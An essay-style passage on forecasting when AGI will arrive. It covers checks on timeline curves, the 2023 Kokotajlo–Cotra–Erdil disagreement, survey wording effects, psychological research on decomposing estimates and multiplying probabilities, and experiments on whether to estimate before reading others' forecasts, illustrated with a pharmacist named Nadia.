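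Writing the timeline down exposed Snodin's assumption about growth, his loose definition and the narrow range of his sources. But he couldn't tell from this which of them were wrong, or in which direction. Someone who discovers that their forecast depends on a 30% chance of explosive growth still needs evidence about growth to judge whether 30% is reasonable. Snodin's gut feeling seems to have been closer to the truth than the model he replaced it with.

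He wasn't sure he believed the result, either. Having real numbers felt like "a bit of a 'moment' psychologically", but he found it hard to accept that there was a significant chance, such as 5%, of 20% growth from 2030 onwards.

### The yearly-chance check

Readers found most of Snodin's assumptions for him. One check that needs no readers is to turn the curve into yearly chances. For any period:

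yearly chance = 1 − (chance of no AGI by the end ÷ chance of no AGI at the start)^(1 ÷ number of years)

In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Irpan published a forecast that gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2045. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant within each period, it rises about eightfold around 2035. In the first 15 years, the chance of no AGI falls from 100% to 90%, so the yearly chance is 1 − 0.9^(1/15), or about 0.7%. In the next 10 years it falls from 90% to 50%, so the yearly chance is 1 − (0.5 ÷ 0.9)^(1/10), or about 5.7%.

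A smoother forecast with the same median would put more probability on the early years. A constant yearly chance of 2.7% would reach 50% after 25 years and give AGI a 34% chance of arriving in the first 15. If the yearly chance instead started near zero and rose steadily, AGI would still have a 22% chance of arriving in the first 15 years. For that figure to be only 10%, the yearly chance has to stay low for a long time and then rise sharply.

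One LessWrong reader thought Irpan's forecast implied "a fairly strong view about how the next 20 years will go", and that the first 15 years deserved much more than 10%. Irpan's previous forecast was even stranger, because it put 40 percentage points in a five-year span. One person discussing it hadn't noticed this until someone else mentioned it, and another said the problem was much more obvious on a graph. Their conversation led to LessWrong's forecasting thread later that year.

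A jump can be reasonable. Someone might believe that AGI needs a certain amount of computing power that nobody will be able to afford before 2035. Ethan Perez made this kind of argument for the peak in his curve. The check shows only that such a curve needs a reason. One reader noticed that Irpan's post had addressed the problem but didn't think it had done so well enough.

Nadia, the pharmacist, can run the same check on the first curve she drew:

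| Period | Points added per year | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 2029–2031 | 5 | 5.6% |
| 2032–2036 | 4 | 5.6% |
| 2037–2046 | 2 | 4.0% |
| 2047–2100 | 0.5 | 1.8% |

Her forecast gives AI the same chance of passing her test in each year from 2029 to 2036, provided it hasn't passed already. She had thought the years before 2032 were the most dangerous for her plans because her curve was steepest there. The curve flattens in the early 2030s only because AI has already passed the test in some of the futures she imagines, which leaves fewer in which it still can.

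The first row is more awkward, because her yearly chance more than doubles at the start of 2029 and nothing on her page explains why. Her reason for expecting fast progress, the rapid improvement of the AI tools at her hospital, applies just as well to 2027. She probably wrote 5% for 2028 because two years felt too soon. If she spreads the same 20% evenly over the five years to 2031, her figure for the end of 2028 becomes about 8.5%. Or she might decide that the jump is right, because a company needs time to turn a capable model into a product that it can sell for less than a worker's wage. She could then write that reason down, and other people could dispute it.

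### Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil in 2023

The check reveals a missing reason in one person's curve. Comparing several people's curves takes longer but can show which reasons they disagree about. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil discussed when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. They were all forecasting the same milestone, so different definitions could not explain much of the gap.

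The three disagreed partly about what AI systems still lacked. It was unclear how well the systems could learn from new material in the middle of a task, and whether they would stay reliable in unfamiliar situations. The three also disagreed about whether a clumsy AI that speeds up AI research would soon lead to something much more general. These differences rested on a deeper disagreement about how much to distrust an argument because its conclusion sounds crazy.

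The gap was even wider for what would come after AGI. Kokotajlo's median for the year in which humanity would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023 was 2031, while Erdil's was 2177. A reader calculated that growth at a constant rate until 2031 would put energy use at about 32 times the 2023 level by 2027, and offered to bet that it wouldn't get that high. Kokotajlo, whose median for energy use in 2027 was the same as the reader's, declined because he didn't expect a constant growth rate. He expected AGI in around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy perhaps three years later.

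Two forecasts can be 146 years apart and still agree about everything anyone could check in the next few years. The reader had assumed that an extreme forecast for 2031 must imply an unusual one for 2027, and only an attempted bet showed that this was wrong.

Over dinner, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on a much better test than the energy question, because the answer comes before the event they really care about. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't code, and he had plenty of ideas for machine-learning experiments that he couldn't carry out himself. He thought that within four years AI would probably be able to do the work of the engineers he would otherwise need. Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15. They agreed that if it happened in the first four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

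### What happened next

About a year later, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research looked back at the discussion and thought most of the disagreements were still open, but that AI had progressed much faster than in the future Erdil considered most typical, in which single AI companies might be making around $30 billion a year after ten years. By September 2026, less than three years after the discussion, Anthropic's yearly revenue rate was about $65 billion. Greenblatt also thought Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario Greenblatt had in mind was a thought experiment, although it ran only about a year ahead of his actual expectations.

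Greenblatt's timeline had moved to roughly halfway between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's. Cotra's had become much shorter too, mainly because AI's performance on tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. She had also expected that by then an AI assistant would book flights and reserve restaurants well enough for her to use it, but she was still getting almost no use out of AI.

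Cotra pointed out that what forecasters should conclude from the missing assistant depends on how they think technology develops. Most people expect a product to be slightly useful for years before it becomes extraordinarily powerful, so for them the lack of an assistant in 2024 was good evidence that superintelligence was a long way off. Kokotajlo had always expected useful assistants to arrive only a year or two before superintelligence, so he learned very little from their absence. Cotra was somewhere in between, and said that if the assistants had also arrived, her timeline would have been the same as his.

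This assumption became apparent because Cotra had made a specific prediction that failed. None of their medians would have revealed it. She had recorded what she thought AI would be doing along the way, as well as when it would reach the milestone, so she could learn from her forecast long before the milestone.

Later events have mostly favoured Kokotajlo on AI research. At the start of 2025 he expected AI to produce impressive but unreliable machine-learning research by the end of the year, and to do such research reliably about two years after that. METR's November 2026 estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic fits this fairly well. But his dates for AGI were too early. In a year-by-year forecast from around the time of the discussion, he gave AGI a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, he and his co-authors do not expect even AI that matches the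 best AI researchers until 2027.

Nobody has settled whether AI that is excellent at AI research will soon be excellent at everything else. Sceptics raised the same objection to the latest forecasts in November 2026, three years after the discussion. Cotra's date of 2036 and Erdil's of 2063 are both still possible. The discussion identified the disagreement well, but better arguments didn't resolve it. Much of the change in views since then has come from watching what AI could do.

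### The same question in other words

All of these cases depend on somebody noticing an assumption. The surveys of AI researchers run by AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, give more controlled evidence about assumptions that nobody notices. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the surveys ask about the same topic in several ways to see whether unimportant changes in wording affect the answers. Each person gets a randomly chosen version, so a large difference between the groups must come from the question, not the people.

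In the 2023 survey, as mentioned earlier, researchers gave much later dates for every job than for every task, and later dates when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers, before anyone had fitted curves to them. These are the medians:

| Question | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|
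| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (jobs) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers who were asked when there would be an even chance of AI doing every task typically said in 20 years, while those who were asked how likely this was within 20 years typically said 30%. For jobs, the first group typically said it would take 70 years to reach an even chance, and the second group typically put the chance at only 10% after 50 years.

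These effects are large compared with the effect of news. Asking for a year instead of a probability moved the combined forecast date for AI being able to do every task by 17 years, while the date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

The gap between forecasts for tasks and for jobs exceeded 60 years in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023. Grace and colleagues point out that the question about all jobs followed questions about specific jobs, and that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Just before the question about all jobs, people also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. Thinking about that occupation probably led them to give a later date for "all jobs", whereas people who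 answered the task question weren't asked for such an example.

A separate calculation suggests that the forecast for jobs is the outlier. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years, compared with direct forecasts of 24 years for every task and 93 for every job. This isn't decisive, because human-level performance in one area falls well short of doing everything, and the calculation doesn't account for any acceleration.

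Adamczewski preferred to combine the two questions, partly because he found that people reported the task result far more often than the job result. His combined curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He was only moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement, and he had very little confidence in his other change, which was to use the median researcher instead of the average. Showing readers both questions makes sense, but a date in the middle doesn't resolve the contradiction if the same person would give two dates 69 years apart for nearly the same event.

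A single curve also hides how much the researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. On the question about jobs, the answers for 2080 to 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so their average is a forecast that hardly anybody holds.

Since the 2023 survey, AI Impacts has published its 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a title that ends "sooner than we thought". In the FAQ, it advises treating all these forecasts as rough estimates and analyzing them more carefully before acting on the exact numbers.

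The researchers mostly had no chance to notice this, because each saw only dates or only probabilities throughout the survey and so couldn't compare their own answers across the two. Someone working alone can make that comparison, as Nadia did when she first drew her curve.

Nadia's milestone is AI that can do at least 90% of the jobs people did entirely on a computer in 2026. Suppose each job consists of 20 different tasks, and AI can do 95% of all tasks. If the tasks it can't do are scattered at random, it can do every part of only 36% of the jobs (0.95²⁰). To do 90% of the jobs, it would have to do about 99.5% of the tasks. The hardest tasks probably cluster in certain jobs, which would make the milestone somewhat easier to reach. But if Nadia was picturing AI that could do 90% of the *tasks* when she drew her curve, her dates are for a much easier milestone than the one she wrote down,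 and she should either rewrite the milestone or move the dates later.

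## Does breaking the question into parts make estimates more accurate?

Breaking a forecast into parts helps other people find its mistakes, but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Psychologists have mostly tested decomposition on quantities that anyone can look up, such as how much tobacco the United States grows. It helps a lot when the quantity is huge and unfamiliar, but sometimes makes estimates of ordinary numbers much worse. There is very little evidence on whether it improves the yes-or-no forecasts that make up a timeline.

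### Tobacco, trousers and Argentine immigrants

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five questions of this kind. Half the students answered directly, while the rest answered smaller questions that the researchers combined into an estimate. For example, to estimate how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970, the second group estimated the population, average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, and how much film each owner used.

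The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both score 5, and a perfect guess scores 1. In 13 comparisons, the students who worked from parts did significantly better in nine and slightly worse in only one (6.0 against 5.9). On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from parts. Working from parts hardly helped with the number of American families, which students could already guess quite well.

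However, two of the paper's authors and another professor chose the parts for these students. In a small side test, 11 students broke two problems up for themselves and did worse on both than 11 students who received a ready-made breakdown. The groups were too small for this to mean much, but the result is a worry for anyone writing a timeline, who has to invent the parts or borrow a model.

In 1988, Donald MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic also found that decomposition improved estimates on similar problems. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed both sets of results, separating the huge, uncertain quantities from the rest. In the 1988 data, decomposition cut the typical error ratio from 99 to 3 on six huge quantities, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 on five smaller ones that people broadly agreed about.

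To test this pattern on new data, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and gave them ten problems:

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
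| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown a year, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

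Decomposition helped with five of the six large quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong call this roughly a 20-fold improvement, but their figure of 19.78 is the median difference between the two error ratios. Dividing one ratio by the other gives an average improvement of a little under fivefold, which is still impressive. The gains for shoes and trousers could easily be due to chance.

The harm on small quantities is less certain than the gain on large ones. Among the small quantities, decomposition made estimates worse by clearly more than chance only for Argentine immigrants, and it improved them for the coin. The size of the harm also depends on where the line between large and small is drawn. MacGregor and Armstrong first defined a large number as one with more than seven digits, then changed this to seven or more after looking at the older data. The area of the United States has exactly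 seven digits. Under the first definition it would count as small, and the median harm for small quantities would almost vanish.

The basic finding is still plausible, because people are bad at very large numbers. One question in the 1975 experiment was about a contest in which Philadelphia schoolchildren sent 66.5 million postcards to a radio station. The published article misprinted the figure as 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the error.

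Breaking questions into parts also made people slightly less overconfident. Those who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who used decomposition expected 33%, and 9% were. They made fewer enormous mistakes but didn't get close to the truth any more often. If the same holds for timelines, decomposition would help more with ruling out absurd dates than with finding the right one.

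### Why the parts sometimes make things worse

Breaking a question into parts makes estimates more accurate when people can estimate the parts better than the whole and their errors aren't all in the same direction. When two estimates are multiplied, the answer is only 4% too low if one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), but 44% too high if both are 20% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

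With more parts, the difference gets larger. Suppose you multiply k parts, each typically wrong by a factor f, and the correlation between any two errors (measured on a logarithmic scale) is r. Then:

typical error of the product = f^√(k + k(k − 1)r)

If an estimate multiplies four parts that are each wrong by a factor of 1.5, the answer is wrong by a factor of 2.3 when the errors are unrelated, 3.6 when their correlation is 0.5, and 5.1 when they are perfectly correlated. Someone whose direct guess is usually within a factor of two is therefore better off guessing directly, while someone whose guess could be off by a factor of 50 can gain a lot from breaking the question into parts.

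The Argentine immigrants problem met neither condition, because people disagreed about each part as widely as they did about the whole, and their errors were related. The median estimate for one part, the US population, was wrong by a factor of about two, which explains little of the 47-fold error. For wheat, the parts were easier to estimate than the total, and decomposition worked well.

### Is an arrival date a large number?

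The result that favours decomposition most strongly doesn't apply directly to a date for AGI, because the date is uncertain but not a large number. If Nadia thinks AGI is 14 years away, her estimate has two digits. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that their definition of "large" depends on the choice of units, and 14 years is about 440 million seconds, but nobody would think about the date in seconds.

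Breaking the question into parts may help with some of the inputs to an AI timeline. The training computation in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, for example, is a number with roughly 36 digits. Nobody has an intuition for a number that large, so splitting it up is surely better than guessing it directly. The estimate could still be far from the truth, because nobody has seen how much computation AGI needs, while the people in these experiments could draw on some knowledge of cars and families.

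Even a huge error in this input may shift the date by only a few years, because the waiting time depends on the input's logarithm. Suppose the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than a forecaster thinks. If effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Cotra's model, the date is 5.4 years later. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI's later data implied, the date is 2.9 years later.

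An error in the growth rate matters much more, because it compounds every year. This is the 44% problem again, with each year as a part and perfectly correlated errors. Over ten years, Cotra's 30% a year for better algorithms makes computation 14 times as effective, while the later estimate of 200% makes it 59,000 times as effective, though neither rate looks extreme. Forecasters should therefore put more effort into estimating growth rates than into the very large quantities that decomposition is supposed to help with.

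Dividing a forecast into scenarios raises a similar problem. Each scenario needs its own weight and date, and the more scenarios you add, the less you know about each one. Earlier theoretical work assumed that people could estimate each scenario equally precisely, regardless of how many there were. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) drops that assumption and finds that splitting can always help, never help, or help only near some best number of scenarios, depending on how precision changes as scenarios are added. This result is mathematical rather than experimental, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of a timeline with 15 scenarios.

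### Long chains of probabilities

Multiplying probabilities can also compound small errors. Ten steps at 80% each give an overall chance of 11%, while ten steps at 90% give 35%. Few people could say whether a given step deserves 80% or 90%, yet using the higher figure for every step more than triples the result.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks breaking a question into parts makes it far too easy to argue that something won't happen. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2% overall. Trump had passed four of the stages by the time Yudkowsky responded in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

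Yudkowsky thinks Silver's mistake was probably to imagine the later stages as they looked in August, instead of in a world where Trump had already won state after state and was therefore much more popular than Silver believed. Even people who know to assume that the earlier stages have happened don't adjust enough, because it is hard to imagine being surprised four times in a row. They also forget that there may be a way around some stages, and they tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If you list enough stages and give each a moderate probability, you can make almost any outcome look very unlikely.

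Conditioning each step on the success of earlier steps can change an estimate a lot. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions favour a ten-step project. If they do, each step has a 95% chance of success; otherwise, each has a 65% chance. The average for any single step is 80%, so treating the steps as independent gives the project a 0.80¹⁰, or 11%, chance of success. The correct figure is the average of 0.95¹⁰ and 0.65¹⁰, which is 31%. After nine successes, you would be almost sure that conditions were favourable, and the tenth step would have a 94% chance of success.

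Some forecasters object to calling this a fallacy. The chain rule for probabilities is a theorem, and if every step is necessary and every probability is properly conditional on the earlier steps, the product is correct. One person who replied to Yudkowsky had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters, and remembered the top forecasters multiplying stages all the time. Others thought the label let people dismiss an argument without finding anything wrong with it. Yudkowsky's worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, but several readers couldn't see which of the errors Kaufman had made.

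One reader found a likely link between steps in Kaufman's cryonics estimate. Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics becoming popular and well funded, which would also make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. Adjusting about 30 separate probabilities for links like this is hard. I would not call the method wrong on this evidence, but people are not very good at imagining such links.

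### A 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043

In a well-known AI timeline forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 at no more than human cost. They multiplied ten probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded, and got 0.4%.

| Step | Their estimate | Position in December 2026 |
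|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | Not yet, but AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | Critics dispute that this is necessary |
| A human's worth of AGI work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | Nobody has such an AGI to price |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | Not yet |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Under way, with a boom in data centres |
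| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | It hasn't so far |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | It hasn't so far |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | It hasn't so far |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% | It hasn't so far |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | It hasn't so far |

The necessary algorithms now look much more than 60% likely to exist by 2043. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028, 15 years earlier. Even forecasters who think that estimate is far too high could reasonably put the chance for 2043 above 60%.

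A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* complained that its estimate for learning speed gave little weight to parallel learning, in which a system learns from many streams of experience at once, although nearly everyone already trained AI this way. The commenter also expected AI to transform the world well before it could learn as quickly as a person. If so, learning that quickly isn't a necessary step, and multiplying by 40% for it wrongly removes more than half of the probability.

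The cost factor has the lowest probability and is the hardest to judge. Suppose an AGI's work cost $2,500 an hour at first. If better algorithms cut that by a factor of three each year, matching Epoch AI's figure for training, it would fall below $25 in a little over four years. Running costs might fall more slowly than training costs, and the first AGI might be far more expensive, but a 16% chance of getting below $25 within two decades seems low. The sceptics have a stronger case on robots, because AI's successes in mathematics and programming are weak evidence that cheap machines will be able to do physical work.

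None of the five derailments has happened so far, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's estimates combine to a 38% chance of avoiding all five for about 20 years. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, getting through the first three and a half years raises the chance only to about 45%.

A critic to whom Sanders replied thought these five numbers were wrongly conditioned. The technical steps have only about a 1% chance of all succeeding by 2043, so if they succeed, it will probably be close to the deadline, with little time left for a derailment. Multiplying the factors is still valid if the technical estimates already assume that nothing derails progress. But then faster technical progress should also raise the later factors. If AGI took only the four years from now to the end of 2030, the same yearly risk would leave an 82% chance of avoiding every derailment.

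Other readers objected that the technical steps are related too, because cheap AGI and a huge expansion of chip production would tend to come together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but replied that their 46% for chips and power already took this into account and would have been much lower without the earlier steps. That reply is correct in principle, but readers can't tell from the number whether the adjustment was large enough.

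They also seem to have missed how much AI could help build its successors. If the acceleration METR found at Anthropic continues, better algorithms, faster learning and lower costs all become more likely together, much as in the favourable world in the calculation above.

If we raise the probabilities for the algorithms and the learning speed to 95% each, the cost to 60% and the chips to 70%, leave the robots at 60%, and put the chance of avoiding derailment at 45%, the product is about 10%, or 25 times the original. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had thought that getting above 10% would take unreasonably high probabilities. These numbers are only illustrative, but none seems outlandish at the end of 2026.

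No single factor explains the original result. Raising only the probability for the cost step from 16% to 60% gives 1.5%, and leaving out the robot step gives 0.7%. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, and multiplying ten moderate probabilities will make almost any event look very unlikely. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's cautious median expert gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039, although by an easier definition. The 2043 estimate can't be scored yet, but it looks much too low, in the way Yudkowsky warned about.

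*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which a long list of alternative routes can make an event look too likely. Ten independent routes to AGI with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works. At 10% each, the total is 65%. Someone who corrects for a long chain of required steps by adding every alternative route they can think of may end up with an estimate that is too high.

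### Testing yes-or-no forecasts

A single estimate can't show whether multiplying probabilities usually works, however good or bad it looks. A large set of forecasts made with and without breaking the question into parts would help. The pseudonymous blogger niplav looked for such evidence and reported the result in *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*.

Most of what niplav found came from a 2006 review of research on forecasting by judgement. In one experiment, people extended a series of past figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. In another, people did better when they estimated the effects of several special events one at a time. According to the review, however, decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra questions tire people.

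Neither experiment closely resembles multiplying the chances of ten future events. On a first skim, Niplav found nothing useful published after 2006. A reader pointed out that superforecasters' standard advice includes breaking questions up, but nobody in the discussion could find a trial that tested that advice on its own.

Sports betting was raised as a counterexample. A team has to win every knockout match to win the World Cup, so the obvious way to estimate its chances is to multiply its chances in each match. A team with a 75% chance in each of five matches has a 24% chance of winning them all. But in this example every step really is necessary and there are thousands of past matches to learn from, while forecasters of AGI have neither advantage.

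Another reader noted that people who break a question into parts usually spend longer thinking about it, so any improvement might come from the extra thought. A fair test would have to give both groups the same amount of time. Niplav proposed a test in which four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, using decomposition on a random selection. Together they could finish 70 forecasts in under six hours.

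This would be well worth doing, but 70 forecasts are probably too few. If 35 use each method and individual Brier scores typically vary by 0.25, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.06 between the two averages. The gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in October 2025 was only 0.02. Detecting a difference that small would take more than a thousand forecasts with each method, or somewhat fewer if people answered the same questions both ways.

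A researcher could run this test cheaply on AI forecasters. The same model could be given thousands of questions, answering each directly in one session and by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps in another, with the same amount of reasoning allowed in both. The questions would have to concern events after the model's training data ends, so that it couldn't recall the answers. The result might not carry over to people, who get tired and lose track, but it would at least show whether multiplying many steps gives estimates that are too low when the forecaster doesn't get tired.

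Nadia can combine her two estimates. When MacGregor and Lichtenstein gave people two estimates of the same quantity from different methods in 1991, most revised answers fell between the two. Nadia's direct estimate for 2036 was 40% and her three steps gave 42%, so she can use 41%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but she made both estimates herself and already knew the first when she worked out the second.

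## Is it better to estimate before seeing other forecasts?

Nadia drew her first curve before she read anyone else's forecast. The most direct experiments suggest that estimating first makes people more accurate. Other experiments suggest that having an opinion, written down or not, makes people worse at using other people's opinions. For a timeline, the order probably matters less than how a person then combines their own estimate with the other forecasts.

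### Guessing ages from photographs

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared estimating before and after seeing advice in five studies. In one, 605 people online guessed the age of a person in a photograph, with a small bonus for getting within three years. Half of them guessed, saw some advice and then could revise their guess. The other half saw the advice before they saw the photograph. The researchers told everyone that the advice was another participant's answer, but it was the median of many people's guesses, which tends to be better than any one person's.

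People who saw the advice first tended to adjust a little up or down from it, so fewer of them ended up close to it than in the group that guessed first. Rader and colleagues call this the push-away effect. They found that people who got advice first had less confidence in it, were more likely to judge it unfavourably and looked for more clues of their own. Someone who hears "41" and then looks at the photograph may notice some grey hair and say 44, while someone who has already guessed 42 will probably take 41 as confirmation and stay near it.

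This wouldn't matter if the advice were poor, but a good median leaves little room for improvement. Most changes to it make it worse.

Poor advice caused the opposite problem. In a study of 1,232 people, some participants received extreme guesses, for example that a man of 40 was 20 or 60. Those who saw such a number first stayed much too close to it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, the people who guessed first were more accurate overall, because bad advice influenced them less and they didn't adjust away from good advice. However, they tended to ignore advice that was far from their own guess. Both orders gave better results than no advice, so Nadia's worst choice would be to draw a curve alone and never read anyone else's.

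A newcomer to AI timelines will probably first see a forecast striking enough to get into the newspapers, such as *AI 2027*, rather than the median forecast. That makes the extreme-advice result the more relevant one, although nobody knows yet which AI forecasts are extreme, whereas the age of a man in a photograph can be looked up.

### Can you ignore a forecast you have already read?

Someone who has already read other people's forecasts might hope to work out what they would have thought without them. Koehler and Beauregard (2006) tested something close to this in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*. They asked students at the University of Waterloo to guess the years of 100 historical events, such as the start of the Ming dynasty and Verdi's composition of *Aida*. Some students saw another student's guess before making their own, and others saw it afterwards.

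In the last of three experiments, with 88 students, those who saw another student's guess before giving their own had to write down what they would have guessed without seeing it. They were bad at reconstructing this independent impression. Their reconstructed guesses were typically 20 years away from the other student's, compared with 55 years for guesses that really were independent.

The students who had seen the other guess first also trusted it more. On average they gave a 54% chance that the true date fell within a set range around it, compared with 49% among students who had guessed first. The range contained the true date for only 15 of the 100 events, so both groups were far too confident. Koehler and Beauregard call the difference an illusion of confirmation, because the students noticed that the other guess agreed with theirs but not how much it had influenced theirs. Once the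 researchers controlled for how close the two guesses were, the difference in trust disappeared.

Ethan Perez's proposal that everyone in the LessWrong thread should show two curves works only if people draw the first one before they read the thread. Someone who reads the thread first and then tries to set aside other people's views will probably still be influenced by them, and then be reassured by how many people agree.

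People who saw the advice first trusted it less in the age study and more in the history study. Part of the reason may be that a photograph gives people something to check the advice against, while a student with no idea when Verdi wrote *Aida* has only the other student's number. The quality of the advice also differed. A single student's guess about a historical date is often far off, and Rader and colleagues also found that people stayed too close to bad numbers they saw first. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. On AGI, though, most newcomers are surely more like the history students. Nadia knows what AI can do in her pharmacy, but she has nothing like a photograph to check a forecast for 2036 against.

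Koehler and Beauregard point out that this hidden influence might sometimes be useful. If people normally give advice too little weight, it could bring them closer to the right weight. They left that question for later research, and another pair of psychologists soon showed how much people lose by sticking to their own views.

### The calories in "D"

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, paid 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. About half knew what each food was, wrote down a guess, saw the guesses of five other people picked at random, and then gave a final answer. The rest knew each food only by a letter, such as "D" or "K", and had to estimate its calories from six other people's guesses.

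| Method | Average error, in calories |
|---|---|
| Guess alone, knowing the food | 91.2 |
| Guess, see five other guesses, revise | 76.2 |
| See six guesses without knowing the food | 66.0 |
| Take the plain average of six guesses | 55.2 |

Students who didn't know which food's calories they were estimating were more accurate than those who did. The informed students kept their first guess 52.5% of the time, even though they could see five other people's guesses. Averaging two guesses would have missed by 74.1 calories, which is about how far off the informed students were with six. The students who didn't know the food had no favoured guess to defend and stayed closer to the middle of the guesses. They were also less confident, giving their answers a 47% chance of being within 15% of the truth, compared with 56% for the informed students.

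This experiment compared people who could form an opinion with people who couldn't. It didn't compare estimating before reading other forecasts with estimating afterwards, so it doesn't show that Nadia should have read them first.

In a second experiment, with 89 participants, the informed group saw the name of the food and all six guesses together, and wrote only a final answer. They missed by 76.0 calories, almost the same as the informed students in the first experiment, who had written a guess first. The uninformed group missed by 66.1. Writing down a guess therefore doesn't seem to have caused the informed group's larger error. People who know that "D" is an orange have a rough figure in mind, and they favour the advice that agrees with it. The two informed groups took part in different experiments, so writing could still have a small effect that this comparison doesn't show.

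The third experiment comes closest to testing what happens when people see advice before forming their own opinion. Forty-six people used five guesses to estimate the calories in an unnamed food, labelled "D", then learned what the food was and could change their answer. They missed by 63.9 calories before they knew and by 66.2 afterwards. Another 46 people, who had known the food from the start, missed by 78.2. Those who learned the food late changed their answers about 80% of the time, by 56 calories on average. Their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, but their accuracy did not improve.

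Participants in this experiment did rather well when they saw other people's guesses first, which seems to contradict the age studies. But none of them guessed before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show that guessing first is worse. They also saw five guesses, which made it harder for any single guess to anchor them, and they had to give an answer based only on those guesses before they could use their own knowledge. Anyone who wants to read other forecasts first could copy this method by collecting several at once and writing down the average before thinking about AI.

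Nadia can't copy the "D" condition, because anyone who knows enough to wonder when AGI will arrive already has some opinion about it. She could give a friend a list of years and ask for the most sensible one without saying what they were for, but averaging them in a spreadsheet would work better, since even the uninformed students' estimates were 11 calories less accurate than the plain average. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel mention a real case of this kind, in which the administrator of a panel of doctors writing guidelines on gallbladder surgery could only average the members' views, without adding a personal opinion.

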